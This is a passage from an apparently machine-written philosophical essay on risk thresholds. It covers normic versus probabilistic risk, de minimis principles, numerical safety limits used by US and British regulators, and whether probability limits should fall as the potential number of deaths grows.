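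Smith next supposes that the land along the river is private, with a high fence and penalties for trespassing. If someone downstream were harmed, we would want to know how they got past the fence and why they took the risk. It would now be abnormal for any particular resident to be harmed, and also for anyone at all to be harmed. But the probabilities can stay the same. If one resident in 1,000 gets to the water, and one in 1,000 of those is harmed, each resident still has a one-in-a-million chance of harm, and the chance that somebody is harmed is still about 63 percent. If the harm is abnormal enough to reach the threshold, the thesis now implies no infringements at the river and one at the pond, so the man should use the river, other things being equal.

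Smith accepts this result. He argues that only the original Risk Thesis, which he rejects, would make the river worse in every version of the case. Anyone who thinks the river is always worse should look for a reason other than rights. He adds that the trespassers would be partly responsible for their own injuries. This claim is plausible for an adult who knows the danger, but less so for a child. With these numbers, the polluter can also expect about 1,000 people to reach the water.

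The rule for groups creates a further difficulty for driving. Smith uses it to show that every ticket in a death lottery carries the highest normic risk, because one ticket has to be drawn and every ticket is an equally normal outcome. By the same rule, if it is a normal outcome of a year's driving in the United States that somebody kills someone, then killing someone is a normal outcome for at least one driver. If the drivers are all alike, it is a normal outcome for every one of them, and driving is a kind of low-risk roulette. To avoid this, Smith would have to say that nobody is killed on US roads in the most normal year, although 39,254 people died in 2024. He could say so, since each of those deaths may have had its own special explanation, but a year without road deaths would then count as normal even though nobody expects one.

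### Why normality might matter

Even if normic risk gives the right verdicts, it is not obvious why anyone should have a right against it. Smith offers a tentative answer based on responsibility. If making toast led to a fatal fire, the death would be partly due to things the man didn't know about or control, such as faulty wiring or a gas leak, so he would not be fully responsible for it. If roulette led to a death, he would be fully responsible, however many revolvers he had chosen from. Smith calls this answer speculative and says it doesn't fully explain why the thesis should be true.

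The pistol with the safety catch suggests that responsibility for a harm doesn't always depend on how normal the harm is. If the catch failed and the sleeper died, the man would have a poor excuse in saying that he neither knew about the fault nor controlled it. He would seem just as responsible as the roulette player, although the death was abnormal. If responsibility is what matters, it might be better to base the right directly on responsibility.

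Smith also mentions that someone could accept both the probabilistic and the normic versions of the High-Risk Thesis, so that a high risk of either kind infringes a right. This combined view would help with a case that Smith raises against his own approach. After an earthquake, 20 supports hold up the roof of a damaged building, and the roof will collapse if any one of them fails. Engineers have tested each support carefully, so each one's failure would be improbable and abnormal. If each support has a 3 percent chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance that the roof collapses is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46 percent. The collapse is still no more normal than the failure of the least reliable support, but the combined view can count the risk as high because of its probability.

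A landlord who let the building to an unsuspecting tenant would clearly wrong him. The normic thesis alone might not give the tenant a right against this, but the combined view would, because his probability of being harmed is high. The combined view also makes the probability threshold easier to place, because the normic half covers low-risk roulette and the threshold only has to cover cases such as reckless driving and unsafe roofs. However, it still gives no right to the million people beyond the fence, because each of them is at low risk by both measures.

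Other critics think it is a more general defect that normic risks do not add up. Hirvelä and Paterson (2024), in *A unified theory of risk*, criticise both the modal and the normic accounts and propose their own. Smith (2026), in *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk*, replies that a new interpretation of the highest degree of normic risk can avoid their criticisms "to an extent". *Three conceptions of risk* (2023) argues that the modal and normic accounts are less suitable than the standard probabilistic one. It also notes that Ebert and colleagues never expected normic risk to do everything a notion of risk has to do. The roof example is a good reason to agree with Ebert and colleagues that we also need probability.

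### Leaving out abnormal disasters

Smith also uses normality to revise the de minimis principle. An agent may ignore any outcome whose abnormality is above a threshold, and weighs the remaining outcomes by their probabilities as usual. A driver may therefore ignore the chance of killing someone on the way to the pharmacy, but nobody may ignore the victim's death in a death lottery.

This version avoids a problem with probability thresholds. Suppose a man wants to drill into his wall, and one in 10,000 houses like his has asbestos in the walls, blue in half of those houses and brown in the other half. If he may ignore chances below 1 in 15,000, he may ignore blue asbestos and brown asbestos, since each has a chance of 1 in 20,000. But he must not ignore asbestos as a whole, so what he should do depends on how he lists the possibilities. If the threshold is on normality instead, "blue or brown"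 is exactly as abnormal as the less abnormal of the two, so if he has to consider asbestos, he has to consider at least one of the kinds.

The roof is still a problem for the revised principle, which might allow someone thinking of moving in to ignore the collapse. Smith leaves this unsolved. Requiring that an outcome be improbable as well as abnormal would not help, because the person could divide the collapse into many outcomes, each as improbable as he likes. The combined view of rights avoids this problem because it applies to the chance that the tenant is harmed at all, which he cannot divide.

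Lundgren and Stefánsson object that the revised principle still treats two playground paints as equal when one of them could harm a child with an extremely abnormal condition. Smith replies that the agent could break such ties by comparing the options' expected values with every possibility included. This works better than Monton's tie-breaker, which applies only when one option is at least as good in every situation. An agent using Smith's tie-breaker would choose the correct brain implant in Barrington's case, for example. But it settles only exact ties, so if the more dangerous paint were a penny cheaper, the principle would allow the analyst to choose it.

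Their next objection is that diabetes, Addison's disease and an underactive thyroid are abnormal conditions, but people shouldn't ignore them because they can be treated effectively. Smith answers that abnormality depends on the evidence. Once a patient has the symptoms, her not having the disease may need more explanation than her having it. Lyme disease is a harder case because it may have no clear symptoms at first. Smith thinks that if he were planning a trip abroad and had no symptoms and no known tick bite, he may ignore the chance that he is infected, but he might have to consider it if he found a bite. This answer is reasonable for a traveller but less convincing for a health service deciding whether to offer a cheap test to millions of people without symptoms.

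The most serious objection is that the worst harms may also be the most abnormal. Lundgren and Stefánsson give the example of radon, a radioactive gas that some building materials release. In their example, very high levels are both more dangerous and more abnormal than ordinary ones, so an abnormality threshold might exclude the levels that people should worry about most. Smith replies that if we know only that radon levels are low on average, a high level in a particular sample would not call for special explanation, and so would not be abnormal. It would call for one if the materials had already passed thorough tests. Here the normic version is more cautious than a probability threshold, which might exclude high levels simply because they are rare.

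Smith does concede that his theory allows people to ignore some extremely severe outcomes, and he thinks it should. Suppose he is choosing between two supermarkets, and the route to the cheaper, closer one passes some diplomatic buildings. Going that way makes him slightly more likely to hit a car carrying an envoy whose absence from urgent negotiations would lead to nuclear war. Even a minute difference in probability, multiplied by the size of the disaster, could outweigh the lower prices and shorter drive. Smith thinks a rational person may choose that supermarket anyway.

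He is probably right about the supermarkets, where the disaster would take a long chain of coincidences. Gary's nuclear car, from Barrington's example, is a harder case because a single ordinary crash would cause the disaster. Each trip has an expected toll of 8,000 deaths, but a crash in that car is just as abnormal as a crash in any other. If the threshold permits a driver to ignore the risk of a fatal accident on the way to the pharmacy, it permits Gary to ignore this risk too. Under the tie-breaker, he should take an ordinary car if the two are otherwise equally good, but if the nuclear car cost a penny less to run, Smith's theory would permit Gary to drive it.

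## The numerical limits regulators use

Philosophers can leave the threshold t unspecified, as Smith does in both of his theories, but a safety inspector needs a number. Public bodies in the United States and Britain have published several. Comparing them requires knowing whose risk each number measures, over what period, and what happens to an activity that exceeds it.

### One in a million over a lifetime

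US agencies needed a numerical risk limit largely because of cancer. Toxicologists traditionally assumed that each person can take in most poisons up to some dose without harm. Adler (2007) explains in *Why De Minimis?* that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies on this assumption for food additives that do not cause cancer. The agency finds a dose with no observed ill effects in animals and divides it by a safety factor, typically 100.

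Scientists stopped believing that carcinogens had a harmless dose, so regulators had to assume that any exposure carried some risk. According to the National Academies' *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management*, a de minimis level can then serve as a policy threshold in place of a scientific one. This explains why agencies wanted a cut-off, but not why it should be one in a million.

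Adler describes three uses of that figure, each applied to the added lifetime risk of cancer. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to consider stricter emission standards for an industry if a pollutant adds more than one in a million to the risk of the most exposed person. The EPA does not require clean-up at inactive waste sites if the added risk is below one in a million for someone with the highest reasonably likely exposure. The FDA licenses certain carcinogenic additives so that the added risk is no more than one in a million even for a person at the 90th percentile of consumption.

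Regulators therefore use the same number as a trigger for further EPA review of air pollution, as the level of risk the EPA may leave alone at a waste site, and as an upper limit on the risk from additives.

### The benzene decision

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) uses a much higher figure for workplaces. It will not regulate a carcinogen if the added cancer risk from a working lifetime of exposure is substantially below 1 in 1,000. That figure also appears in a 1980 Supreme Court decision.

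Benzene causes leukaemia at high exposures. In 1978 OSHA cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1, although it had little evidence about the danger at 10. Its policy was to assume that no level of a carcinogen is safe and to require the lowest level that industry could feasibly achieve. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld a lower court's decision to strike down the new limit, because OSHA had not first found that benzene posed a "significant" risk at existing levels.

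Justice Stevens's main opinion in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* illustrates "significant" with two examples. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant. If regularly inhaling petrol vapours that are 2 percent benzene had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant. The opinion adds that the requirement of significant risk is "not a mathematical straitjacket", and that OSHA does not have to calculate the exact probability of harm. Stevens wrote for only three of the nine justices here, since Justice Powell joined most of the opinion but not this part.

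The gap between the two odds is also smaller than it looks, because one is for a single drink of water and the other is for regular exposure to petrol vapours. Eight drinks a day for 70 years is about 204,000 drinks. At one in a billion each, the total risk is about 1 in 4,900, or a fifth of the risk from the petrol vapours.

The opinion gives little guidance on the cases in between. The Court considered whether OSHA might have thought it worthwhile to save two lives every six years among 30,000 workers, but found that the agency had never said so. That would reduce each worker's risk of death by 1 in 90,000 per year, or 1 in 2,000 over a 45-year career.

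OSHA may not require a precaution, however cheap, against a risk that is not "significant." This limit is harder to defend than a rule that merely lets an agency leave small risks alone, because it can protect an employer who has no good reason for imposing the risk.

### A thousandth of the accident risk

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set its safety goals as a fraction of the risks people already bear. For an average person living near a nuclear power plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 percent of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. A second goal applies the same fraction to cancer deaths in the nearby population. The NRC adopted these goals in a policy statement, not a regulation, but they influenced its later decisions, including its guidelines for analysing changes to existing plants.

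Adler translates the NRC's accident goal into a chance of 1 in 2 million a year, which implies a background risk of about 1 in 2,000 a year. The NRC's figure has a rationale that a bare one in a million lacks, which is that people who already live with a 1 in 2,000 risk would hardly notice if that risk rose by a thousandth.

But the rationale covers only one plant at a time. A thousand activities that each added 0.1 percent would double everyone's risk of accidental death. The goal also depends on dangers unrelated to reactors. If ordinary accidents became twice as common, the plant could be twice as dangerous and still meet the goal. Yet people who already face more danger surely have at least as strong a claim to be spared extra risk.

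### Britain's two lines

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) uses two thresholds for the annual risk of death, set out in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). The upper threshold is 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have to bear a risk for society's wider benefit. A risk above it is unacceptable whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to allow it. The lower threshold is 1 in a million for both groups, and a risk below it is "broadly acceptable". Anyone who creates a risk between the two thresholds must make it as low as reasonably practicable.

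HSE's approach combines views that philosophers usually treat as rivals. It bases the upper line on the idea that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection, which is similar to the High-Risk Thesis. Between the upper and lower lines, it mostly weighs costs against benefits, as McCarthy would.

Inspectors would not usually ask firms to do more about risks below the lower line, but firms must still take any reasonably practicable precaution, so the line is not a strict de minimis rule. For example, in the late 1990s the public's average risk of death from using gas was about 1 in 1.5 million a year, but HSE still took firm action against landlords who skipped simple safety checks, often endangering young tenants. A strict de minimis rule would have let those landlords ignore the danger, at least if regulators judged it by the national average.

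HSE admits that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999–2000 the death rate in agriculture, hunting, forestry and fishing, excluding sea fishing, was 1 in 12,984. This was higher than the rate in construction or mining, but only about a thirteenth of the limit for workers. Most of the protection therefore has to come from the duty that applies to risks between the upper and lower limits.

HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, explained how inspectors should apply this duty at sites with major chemical hazards. The operator had to ask what more it could do to reduce the risk, and then why it had not done so. It could refuse a reasonable measure only if the cost was "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. HSE assumed that the cost-to-benefit ratio needed to justify refusal would be at least 1 and would rise with the level of risk. One suggested maximum was 10.

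Suppose a plant exposes each of 100 neighbours to a 1 in 20,000 chance of death per year, and a £400,000 barrier would halve that risk for 20 years. The barrier would prevent 0.05 deaths on average, which is worth £82,500 at the guidance's 2008 figure of £1.65 million per death. Because the barrier costs nearly five times its benefit, an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it. But the operator must build it if the ratio of cost to benefit needed to justify leaving it out is 5 or more, which is plausible for a risk this close to the upper limit. McCarthy's requirement that the good greatly outweigh the burden works in the same way, with the money saved by leaving out the barrier as the good.

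The duty may soon change in the nuclear industry. Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk* reports that a government taskforce proposed in 2025 that the legal test should be what is "proportionate" instead of whether a measure is grossly disproportionate. The government's response of March 2026 supports all 47 recommendations, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026). In a statement on the UK Parliament website, ministers promised an independent panel to review how the nuclear sector interprets the framework. If "proportionate" comes to mean only that a measure's costs do not exceed its benefits, the operator in the example could refuse to build the barrier. HSE (2025) is reviewing its guidelines for inspectors but does not intend to change the framework's principles.

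### Different people and different periods

The table converts the limits to yearly figures, assuming a 70-year life and a 45-year career. The EPA, FDA and OSHA figures are risks of cancer, and the others are risks of death.

| Limit | Whose risk | Chance per year | What the number marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA, waste sites | Person with high exposure | 1 in 70 million | No clean-up required below it |
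| FDA, additives | Heavy consumer | 1 in 70 million | Ceiling for a licence |
| NRC, accidents | Average person near a plant | 1 in 2 million | Goal for regulators |
| HSE, lower line | Worker or member of the public | 1 in 1 million | Usually no further action below it |
| OSHA, carcinogens | Worker exposed for a whole career | 1 in 45,000 | No regulation well below it |
| HSE, upper line | Member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | Ceiling, with rare exceptions |
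| HSE, upper line | Worker | 1 in 1,000 | Ceiling, with rare exceptions |

The EPA's one-in-a-million threshold is 70 times stricter than HSE's because it applies to risk over a 70-year lifetime, while HSE's applies to risk per year. Someone who spent 70 years at HSE's lower threshold would have a total risk of about 1 in 14,000.

The probability of a flood depends heavily on the period considered. US engineers have designed many levees to hold the "100-year flood", which has a 1 percent chance of being exceeded in any year. The designs do not account for larger floods. Yet someone who lives behind such a levee for 70 years has about a 50 percent chance of seeing at least one larger flood (1 − 0.99⁷⁰ ≈ 0.505).

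All the limits in the table apply to one person's risk, so like the High-Risk Thesis in the case of the polluted river, they don't account for how many people bear the risk. In an example from the National Academies chapter, a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death leads to one expected death every thousand years if 1,000 people bear it, but 230 every year if the whole US population of the time does. HSE does have a separate limit for single accidents that could kill many people.

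### Why a perfect regulator would not use a cut-off

Adler argues that none of the main moral theories clearly gives a fully rational and conscientious regulator a reason to use such cut-offs. He starts with theories that judge policies by people's welfare. If p is the probability of some outcome, such as a chemical leak, the value of a policy is:

p × (expected welfare if the leak happens) + (1 − p) × (expected welfare if it does not)

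As p falls, the possibility of a leak counts for less, but it doesn't suddenly stop counting at any value of p. The same is true under a theory on which only health matters.

Adler also argues against using rights to justify a threshold, though it is plausible that small risks do not wrong anyone. He imagines a chemical that affects only people with a very rare mutation. One form of the chemical kills them early. Another also kills them early but greatly improves their health until then. A polluter releases the chemical, and someone with the mutation dies. If rights cover only risks above a threshold, the polluter has done nothing wrong in either case, because the victim was so unlikely to have the mutation. Adler thinks the polluter did act wrongly if the form released had no benefit.

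He makes the same point with numbers in his other example, where a factory can save money by using a dirtier process and each death counts as a cost of $6 million.

| Version | Highest individual risk | Extra deaths per year | Cost of the deaths | Money saved | Savings ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | $60 million | $70 million | 1.2 |
| Less dangerous | 1 in 1 million | 0.1 | $0.6 million | $70 million | 117 |
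| Less dangerous and less useful | 1 in 1 million | 0.1 | $0.6 million | $0.7 million | 1.2 |

Adler assumes that anyone who believes in rights would require savings well above the cost of the deaths. On that view, the original process is wrong and the second version may be permissible. The third version is wrong for the same reason as the original, although nobody's risk exceeds one in a million. A cut-off of one in a million would treat the second and third versions alike.

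He also denies that a risk is acceptable if it is no greater than the risks people impose on one another. As with Song's principle of reciprocity, equal exposure is not enough, because only the benefit people get from a practice can compensate them for its danger. This is another reason not to use background risk as a standard for what people may do to each other.

Adler accepts that real regulators' limited time could justify some cut-offs. An agency might screen chemicals by individual risk and fully analyse only those above a set level. But he sees no good way to tell which cut-offs are worth using. To find out whether a shortcut beats a full analysis in a particular case, the agency would have to know what the full analysis would recommend, which means doing the work the shortcut was meant to save.

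That argument is strong for a single decision but weaker for a rule that an agency uses hundreds of times. The agency could fully analyse a sample of chemicals, see how often the cut-off would have led to a serious mistake, and adjust it accordingly. Analysing the sample would cost money, but it would make every later decision cheaper.

Another practical defence is that officials cannot bend a bright-line rule as easily as a vague standard. Adler doubts that a probability cut-off is clear enough to have this advantage. Someone has to estimate the risk before comparing it with the cut-off, and experts can often dispute the estimate.

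### Probability is not enough

In *Technological risk and small probabilities*, Shrader-Frechette (1985) criticises the position that society should ignore any risk with an average yearly chance of death below one in a million. She reports that this position underlay most US policy on acceptable risk at the time. She examines defences of it from decision theory, ontology and epistemology, and concludes that they most often fail because they assume that a low probability is enough to make a risk acceptable. She suggests weighting risks, costs and benefits according to different ethical criteria instead.

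HSE's lower line is at exactly the level she discusses, but her objection is weaker against it because HSE still expects firms to take reasonable precautions below the line, and it acted against the landlords. The objection applies more directly to the waste-site rule. If the EPA may leave a site alone because the added risk is one in two million, it need not consider whether a day's work would remove the danger, or whether the people nearby benefited from the factory that left the waste.

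### Stricter than cost-benefit analysis

Adler and Shrader-Frechette object to regulators who disregard small risks. Economists more often complain that regulators spend too much on reducing them. *Pressing Precaution Beyond the Point of Cost-Justification* (Keating 2003) defends two legal standards that can require such spending. Under the safety standard, an activity must not create any significant risk of physical harm. The feasibility standard requires people to reduce significant risks as far as they can without crippling the activity. Under cost-benefit analysis, precautions stop when another dollar would prevent less than a dollar's worth of harm.

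Suppose fumes give each of a plant's 1,000 workers a 1 in 200 chance of a fatal cancer. Suppose also that a death counts as a $10 million cost and that a risk above 1 in 5,000 is significant. Ventilation would cost $10 million and lower the risk to 1 in 500. Sealed equipment would cost another $40 million and lower it to 1 in 1,000. Replacing the process would lower it to 1 in 10,000 but bankrupt the plant.

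Ventilation prevents three deaths, a benefit valued at $30 million, so it passes a cost-benefit test. The sealed equipment prevents one more death for $40 million and fails the test, but the feasibility standard requires it if the plant can afford it. The safety standard requires the new process, even if the plant closes.

The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 is an example of the safety standard. Keating, in *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, explains that the Act permits pesticide residue on food only if there is "reasonable certainty" of no harm from all exposures to the chemical together, with an extra margin for infants and children. Regulators do not consider the cost. Because they add up exposures from different sources, the Act also avoids part of the problem with the NRC's goal, though only for one chemical at a time.

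Keating bases his defence on fairness. If an injury can be fully repaired, the person who profited from the risk can pay the victim afterwards. Money cannot repair death or permanent disability, so the terms on which those risks are imposed have to be fair from the start. In his view, it is unfair to let someone's small gains count against another person's life, however many such gains there are. In his later article, he adds that serious injury is bad for people whatever they want to do, whereas the value of most benefits depends on a person's aims. For example, extraordinary hand-eye coordination is indispensable to a top tennis player but nearly useless to a law professor.

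The usual objection is that the extra money could save more lives elsewhere. Keating replies that this reasoning has bizarre implications. He cites a statistician who noted that being unmarried shortens a man's life expectancy by 3,500 days on average, compared with 2,250 for smoking, and suggested that a rational government would set up computer dating services before legislating about diet drinks. The example shows that a government's duty to protect people from one another is more than a duty to lengthen lives. But it doesn't answer the objection if another factory could use the same $40 million to save four of its own workers from its fumes, because those workers have the same kind of claim and there are more of them.

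The feasibility standard also makes a worker's protection depend on the employer's finances. If the plant could not afford sealed equipment, its workers would face twice the risk that workers at a richer plant face, which is hard to defend as fair.

Both of Keating's standards apply only to significant risks, so they depend on a threshold as much as the High-Risk Thesis does. If a million people each faced an insignificant risk, neither standard would require any precaution, although cost-benefit analysis might.

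### Where laypeople draw the line

Regulators chose their numbers without asking the public where a risk becomes negligible. Researchers later put that question to the public in two surveys, with a total of 1,350 lay respondents. In one, they gave people background on risk and then asked them a structured series of questions about an involuntary lifetime risk of early death, using a consumer product as the example. Respondents had to say at what level the risk became "so small you would not spend a moment thinking about it", and at what level it became so large that they would strongly object on ethical grounds to ever facing it. In the other survey, a separate sample answered parallel questions about the cost of regulations.

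Answers varied a lot, but the typical respondent considered a lifetime risk negligible at 1 in 770,000 and intolerable at 1 in 570. The first figure is close to the one in a million that US agencies use. The second amounts to about 1 in 40,000 a year, which is four times as strict as HSE's upper limit for the public.

These figures are a rough guide at best. The survey took place early in the Covid-19 pandemic, and a few respondents used the disease's death rate as a reference point. One respondent chose 1 in 35 as intolerable because it was the chance of "being called on in class when you don't know the answer". The question about negligible risk also asked what people would think about. As with Buffon's man of 56, the answers do not settle what risks people should consider or may impose on others.

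Another difficulty is that negligible costs add up across people. The typical respondent regarded a regulatory cost of $25 a year as negligible and $775 as intolerable. If a rule cost each person $25 a year for 70 years and removed a lifetime risk of 1 in 770,000, each person would pay a negligible amount to escape a negligible risk, but together they would spend about $1.3 billion for every life saved.

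## Whether the threshold should fall as the possible harm grows

Britain's HSE sets a threshold of one in a million for a person's yearly risk of death, and the threshold is the same whether an accident would kill one person or a whole town. If it should be lower for the town, regulators need a sliding threshold, a probability limit that changes with the size of the possible harm or benefit.

### Worse injuries and more victims

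A harm can grow by getting worse for each person. As Thomson points out, a one-in-ten chance of death is quite different from a one-in-ten chance of a bruise. A harm can also grow by affecting more people, and the disagreement is about this kind of growth.

Hardly anyone thinks that the same probability limit should apply to bruises and deaths. On the scale from the log case, a bruise counts as 1 unit of harm, a broken arm as 100 and death as 100,000. A limit of one in a million for death allows an expected harm of 0.1 units, which is equivalent to a 1 in 1,000 chance of a broken arm or a 1 in 10 chance of a bruise. Thomson's one-in-ten chance of a bruise is exactly at this limit, while her one-in-ten chance of death is 100,000 times the limit.

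The limit need not follow expected harm so closely. Shelly Kagan, in *The Limits of Morality* (1989), thinks that a sliding threshold is the only solution to the paralysis problem available to someone who believes in rights, and that it could slide in several ways. Kagan's threshold is the amount of good an act must do before it may infringe a right, and it rises with the risk. It therefore also determines the highest risk that a given amount of good can justify. On McCarthy's view, doubling the risk doubles the good required. Kagan doesn't require this, and he also allows two acts with the same expected harm to have different thresholds.

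For example, a man who punches a stranger on the arm is certain to cause a bruise, an expected harm of 1 unit. If a death counts as 100,000 units, a driver who exposes a pedestrian to a 1 in 100,000 chance of death also imposes an expected harm of 1 unit. If the threshold depends only on expected harm, any good that justifies the drive would justify the punch. Kagan's version allows a much higher threshold for the punch. It would also let a defender of rights say that a wish for toast justifies a tiny risk to a neighbour but doesn't justify stealing a cent from her purse. However, expected harm provides a way to calculate the threshold, and anyone who gives it up has to find another method or rely on intuition about each case.

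### Dividing the limit by the number of deaths

A simple formula shows how much depends on the way we count victims. Suppose an act will either kill N people together or harm nobody, and that the good it does is fixed. If the limit for one death is one in a million, the limit for N deaths could be:

1/1,000,000 ÷ Nᵃ

The exponent a determines how fast the limit falls. The table applies the formula to an accident that would kill 100 people and to one that would kill all eight billion people alive.

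| a | Limit for 100 deaths | Limit for 8 billion deaths | Expected deaths at the second limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 8,000 |
| ½ | 1 in 10 million | 1.1 in 10¹¹ | 0.09 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 million | 1.25 in 10¹⁶ | 0.000001 |
| 2 | 1 in 10 billion | 1.6 in 10²⁶ | about 1 in 10¹⁶ |

With a = 0, the number of deaths makes no difference to the limit. With a = 1, every death counts equally, so the expected number of deaths at the limit is always 0.000001. With a = 2, a death in a large disaster counts for more than a death on its own, so killing 100 people at once is as bad as killing 10,000 separately. With a = ½, a death in a large disaster counts for less, so killing 100 people at once is as bad as killing 10 separately.

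An exponent of 2 is hard to accept for ordinary accidents, because if a hundred people die, about as many families lose someone whether it happens in one crash or in a hundred. A high exponent is more plausible for human extinction, since nobody would be left to recover. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, asks whether it would be far worse if everyone died than if almost everyone did. Many people would say yes, but if their reason is all the people who would never be born, that supports using a larger N, and the exponent can stay at 1.

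The formula also assumes that the good is fixed, but it may grow with the number of people at risk. Suppose a medicine for the whole world would do each person a modest amount of good but had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone who took it. Its total benefit and expected number of deaths would both be eight billion times what they would be for one patient. If the medicine is worth the risk for one patient, simple weighing implies that it is worth giving to everyone. Anyone who hesitates to do that must think either that the deaths of all humanity together are worse than eight billion separate deaths, or that benefits to many people shouldn't simply add up.

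A rights theorist who looks only at each person's own risk has a good reason to keep a = 0. If an act has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, each person has a one-in-a-million chance of dying, the same as if nobody else were in danger. So if that risk is too low to infringe a right when one person bears it, it is also too low when everyone does.

Even this theorist might lower the limit a little, because a shared disaster can be a worse harm to each person in it. A mother whose children would die with her has more to lose than one who would die alone. But the harm to each person can hardly be eight billion times worse. Keeping a = 0 for rights also doesn't make the act permissible, since Thomson can call an act wrong without finding anyone whose right it infringed. McCarthy, who lets the rights of different people add up, would presumably end up close to a = 1.

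### Reasons to lower the limit

Parfit (1981), in *Correspondence*, argued briefly for taking the number of people affected into account. He was replying to writers who thought that a utilitarian should ignore very tiny chances and so would have no reason to vote. One estimate put the chance that a single vote would decide a US presidential election at 1 in 100 million. Since there were 200 million Americans, Parfit calculated that voting is worthwhile if the better candidate's average benefit to each American would be more than half the burden of casting the vote.

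Parfit allowed that it may be irrational to worry about a one-in-a-million chance of accidentally causing one death. But most of us don't believe it would be irrational for a nuclear engineer to think about the same chance of killing a million people. Parfit wrote that the large number "roughly cancels out the smallness of the chance".

This is convincing as an argument about which risks people may ignore. A fixed threshold makes an agent insensitive to how bad an outcome would be, as Barrington showed with the nuclear car, and a threshold that falls as the number of possible deaths rises would reduce this problem. The argument doesn't show where a right begins or what is forbidden outright, because an engineer who considers the danger might still decide that the reactor is worth the risk.

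Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, also treats the falling threshold as a rule about attention. The more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price compares this to a criminal trial, where the prosecution bears the heavier burden of proof because convicting an innocent person is such a serious mistake. Similarly, people who want to dismiss a possible catastrophe should have to meet a higher standard than those who want to investigate it.

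Aviation authorities go further and set limits according to severity. Under US and European guidance for certifying large airliners, a failure that could kill or badly injure a few people on board should occur no more than about once in 10 million flight hours. For a failure that could kill most of those on board, the limit is about once in a billion hours. If the first failure would kill 2 people and the second 200, a hundredfold increase in deaths lowers the limit by a factor of 100, which corresponds to a = 1.

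Some regulators of dangerous industrial sites have used a steeper slope. Dutch guidance long set targets of below 1 in 100,000 a year for accidents with at least 10 deaths, below 1 in 10 million for those with at least 100, and below 1 in a billion for those with at least 1,000. Each tenfold increase in deaths lowered the target a hundredfold, so a = 2. HSE uses a single point, and regards an accident that could kill 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likelier than 1 in 5,000 a year. This limit can rule out a plant that meets the limits on individual risk. Suppose an accident with exactly that chance would kill 50 of the 1,000 people who live nearby, each equally likely to be a victim. Each person's risk would be 1 in 100,000 a year, a tenth of HSE's upper limit for the public.

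These rules show that a falling limit can work in practice when the worst accident kills hundreds or thousands. Kent extends such a limit to accidents that could kill everyone on Earth. British radiation guidance required operators to keep reducing the risk from buried nuclear waste until it was below one in a million a year, for accidents that would typically kill about five people. Kent assumes that killing N people is at least N times as bad as killing one, and that people should be, if anything, averse to gambling with lives. On those assumptions, a limit consistent with the waste policy would keep the yearly chance of killing six billion people well below 1 in 10¹⁵. Counting everyone who might live over the next billion years lowers the limit to 1 in 10²².

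### When tiny chances decide everything

The main objection to limits like these is that, if they keep falling as the possible harm grows, the chance of some remote disaster may end up determining every choice. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, points out that even crossing a street has some chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start the First World War. He puts that chance above 1 in 10³⁰. He also takes from Nick Bostrom a conservative estimate that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future. With a = 2 and that many lives at stake, the limit is 1 in 10³⁸, so the paralysis problem returns and nobody may cross a street.

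Lowering the exponent doesn't help if the harm is unbounded, because for any a above zero, a large enough N brings the limit as close to zero as one likes. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas raise a similar problem for theories they call reckless, in which a big enough payoff can make up for almost any drop in its probability. They argue that under such theories, any chance of an infinite payoff, however tiny, is better than any certain finite payoff.

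One reply is that a sensible limit would stop falling long before this point. “Most* small probabilities aren’t pascalian” contrasts everyday one-in-a-million risks with a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of affecting 10⁴⁰ lives. It would be strange to treat the second as the same as affecting 10²⁰ lives for certain. If only people now alive count towards N, the limit with a = 1 never falls below 1.25 in 10¹⁶. This avoids the worst results but gives no weight to later generations. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone means 8,000 deaths on average. He thinks this figure deserves very serious weight, but he won't call such a risk forbidden on that basis alone.

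Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) give another reply in *Probing the Improbable*. Nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. But since there is no plausible way for this to happen, it seems just as likely that not dropping the pencil will destroy the world. The two dangers cancel out, so they give people no reason to avoid dropping pencils.

This works only if people are comparing their options. Suppose instead that an act is forbidden whenever its chance of disaster exceeds the limit, whatever the alternatives. If that chance is 1 in 10²⁵ whether or not I drop the pencil, and the limit is 1.6 in 10²⁶, then dropping it and not dropping it are both forbidden. So someone who accepts a limit that falls steeply as the harm grows should probably use it to decide which dangers deserve attention, and then compare the danger of acting with the danger of doing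 nothing.

### The trouble with overlooking small risks

The precautionary principle calls for public policy to protect against possible catastrophes even while the science is uncertain. Most of its defenders accept some trade-offs between catastrophic risk and ordinary benefits. But if every increase in catastrophic risk matters more than any ordinary benefit, no such trade-off is possible. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, argues that the principle must therefore either treat some differences in catastrophic risk as too small to matter or set a cut-off below which catastrophic risk is acceptable.

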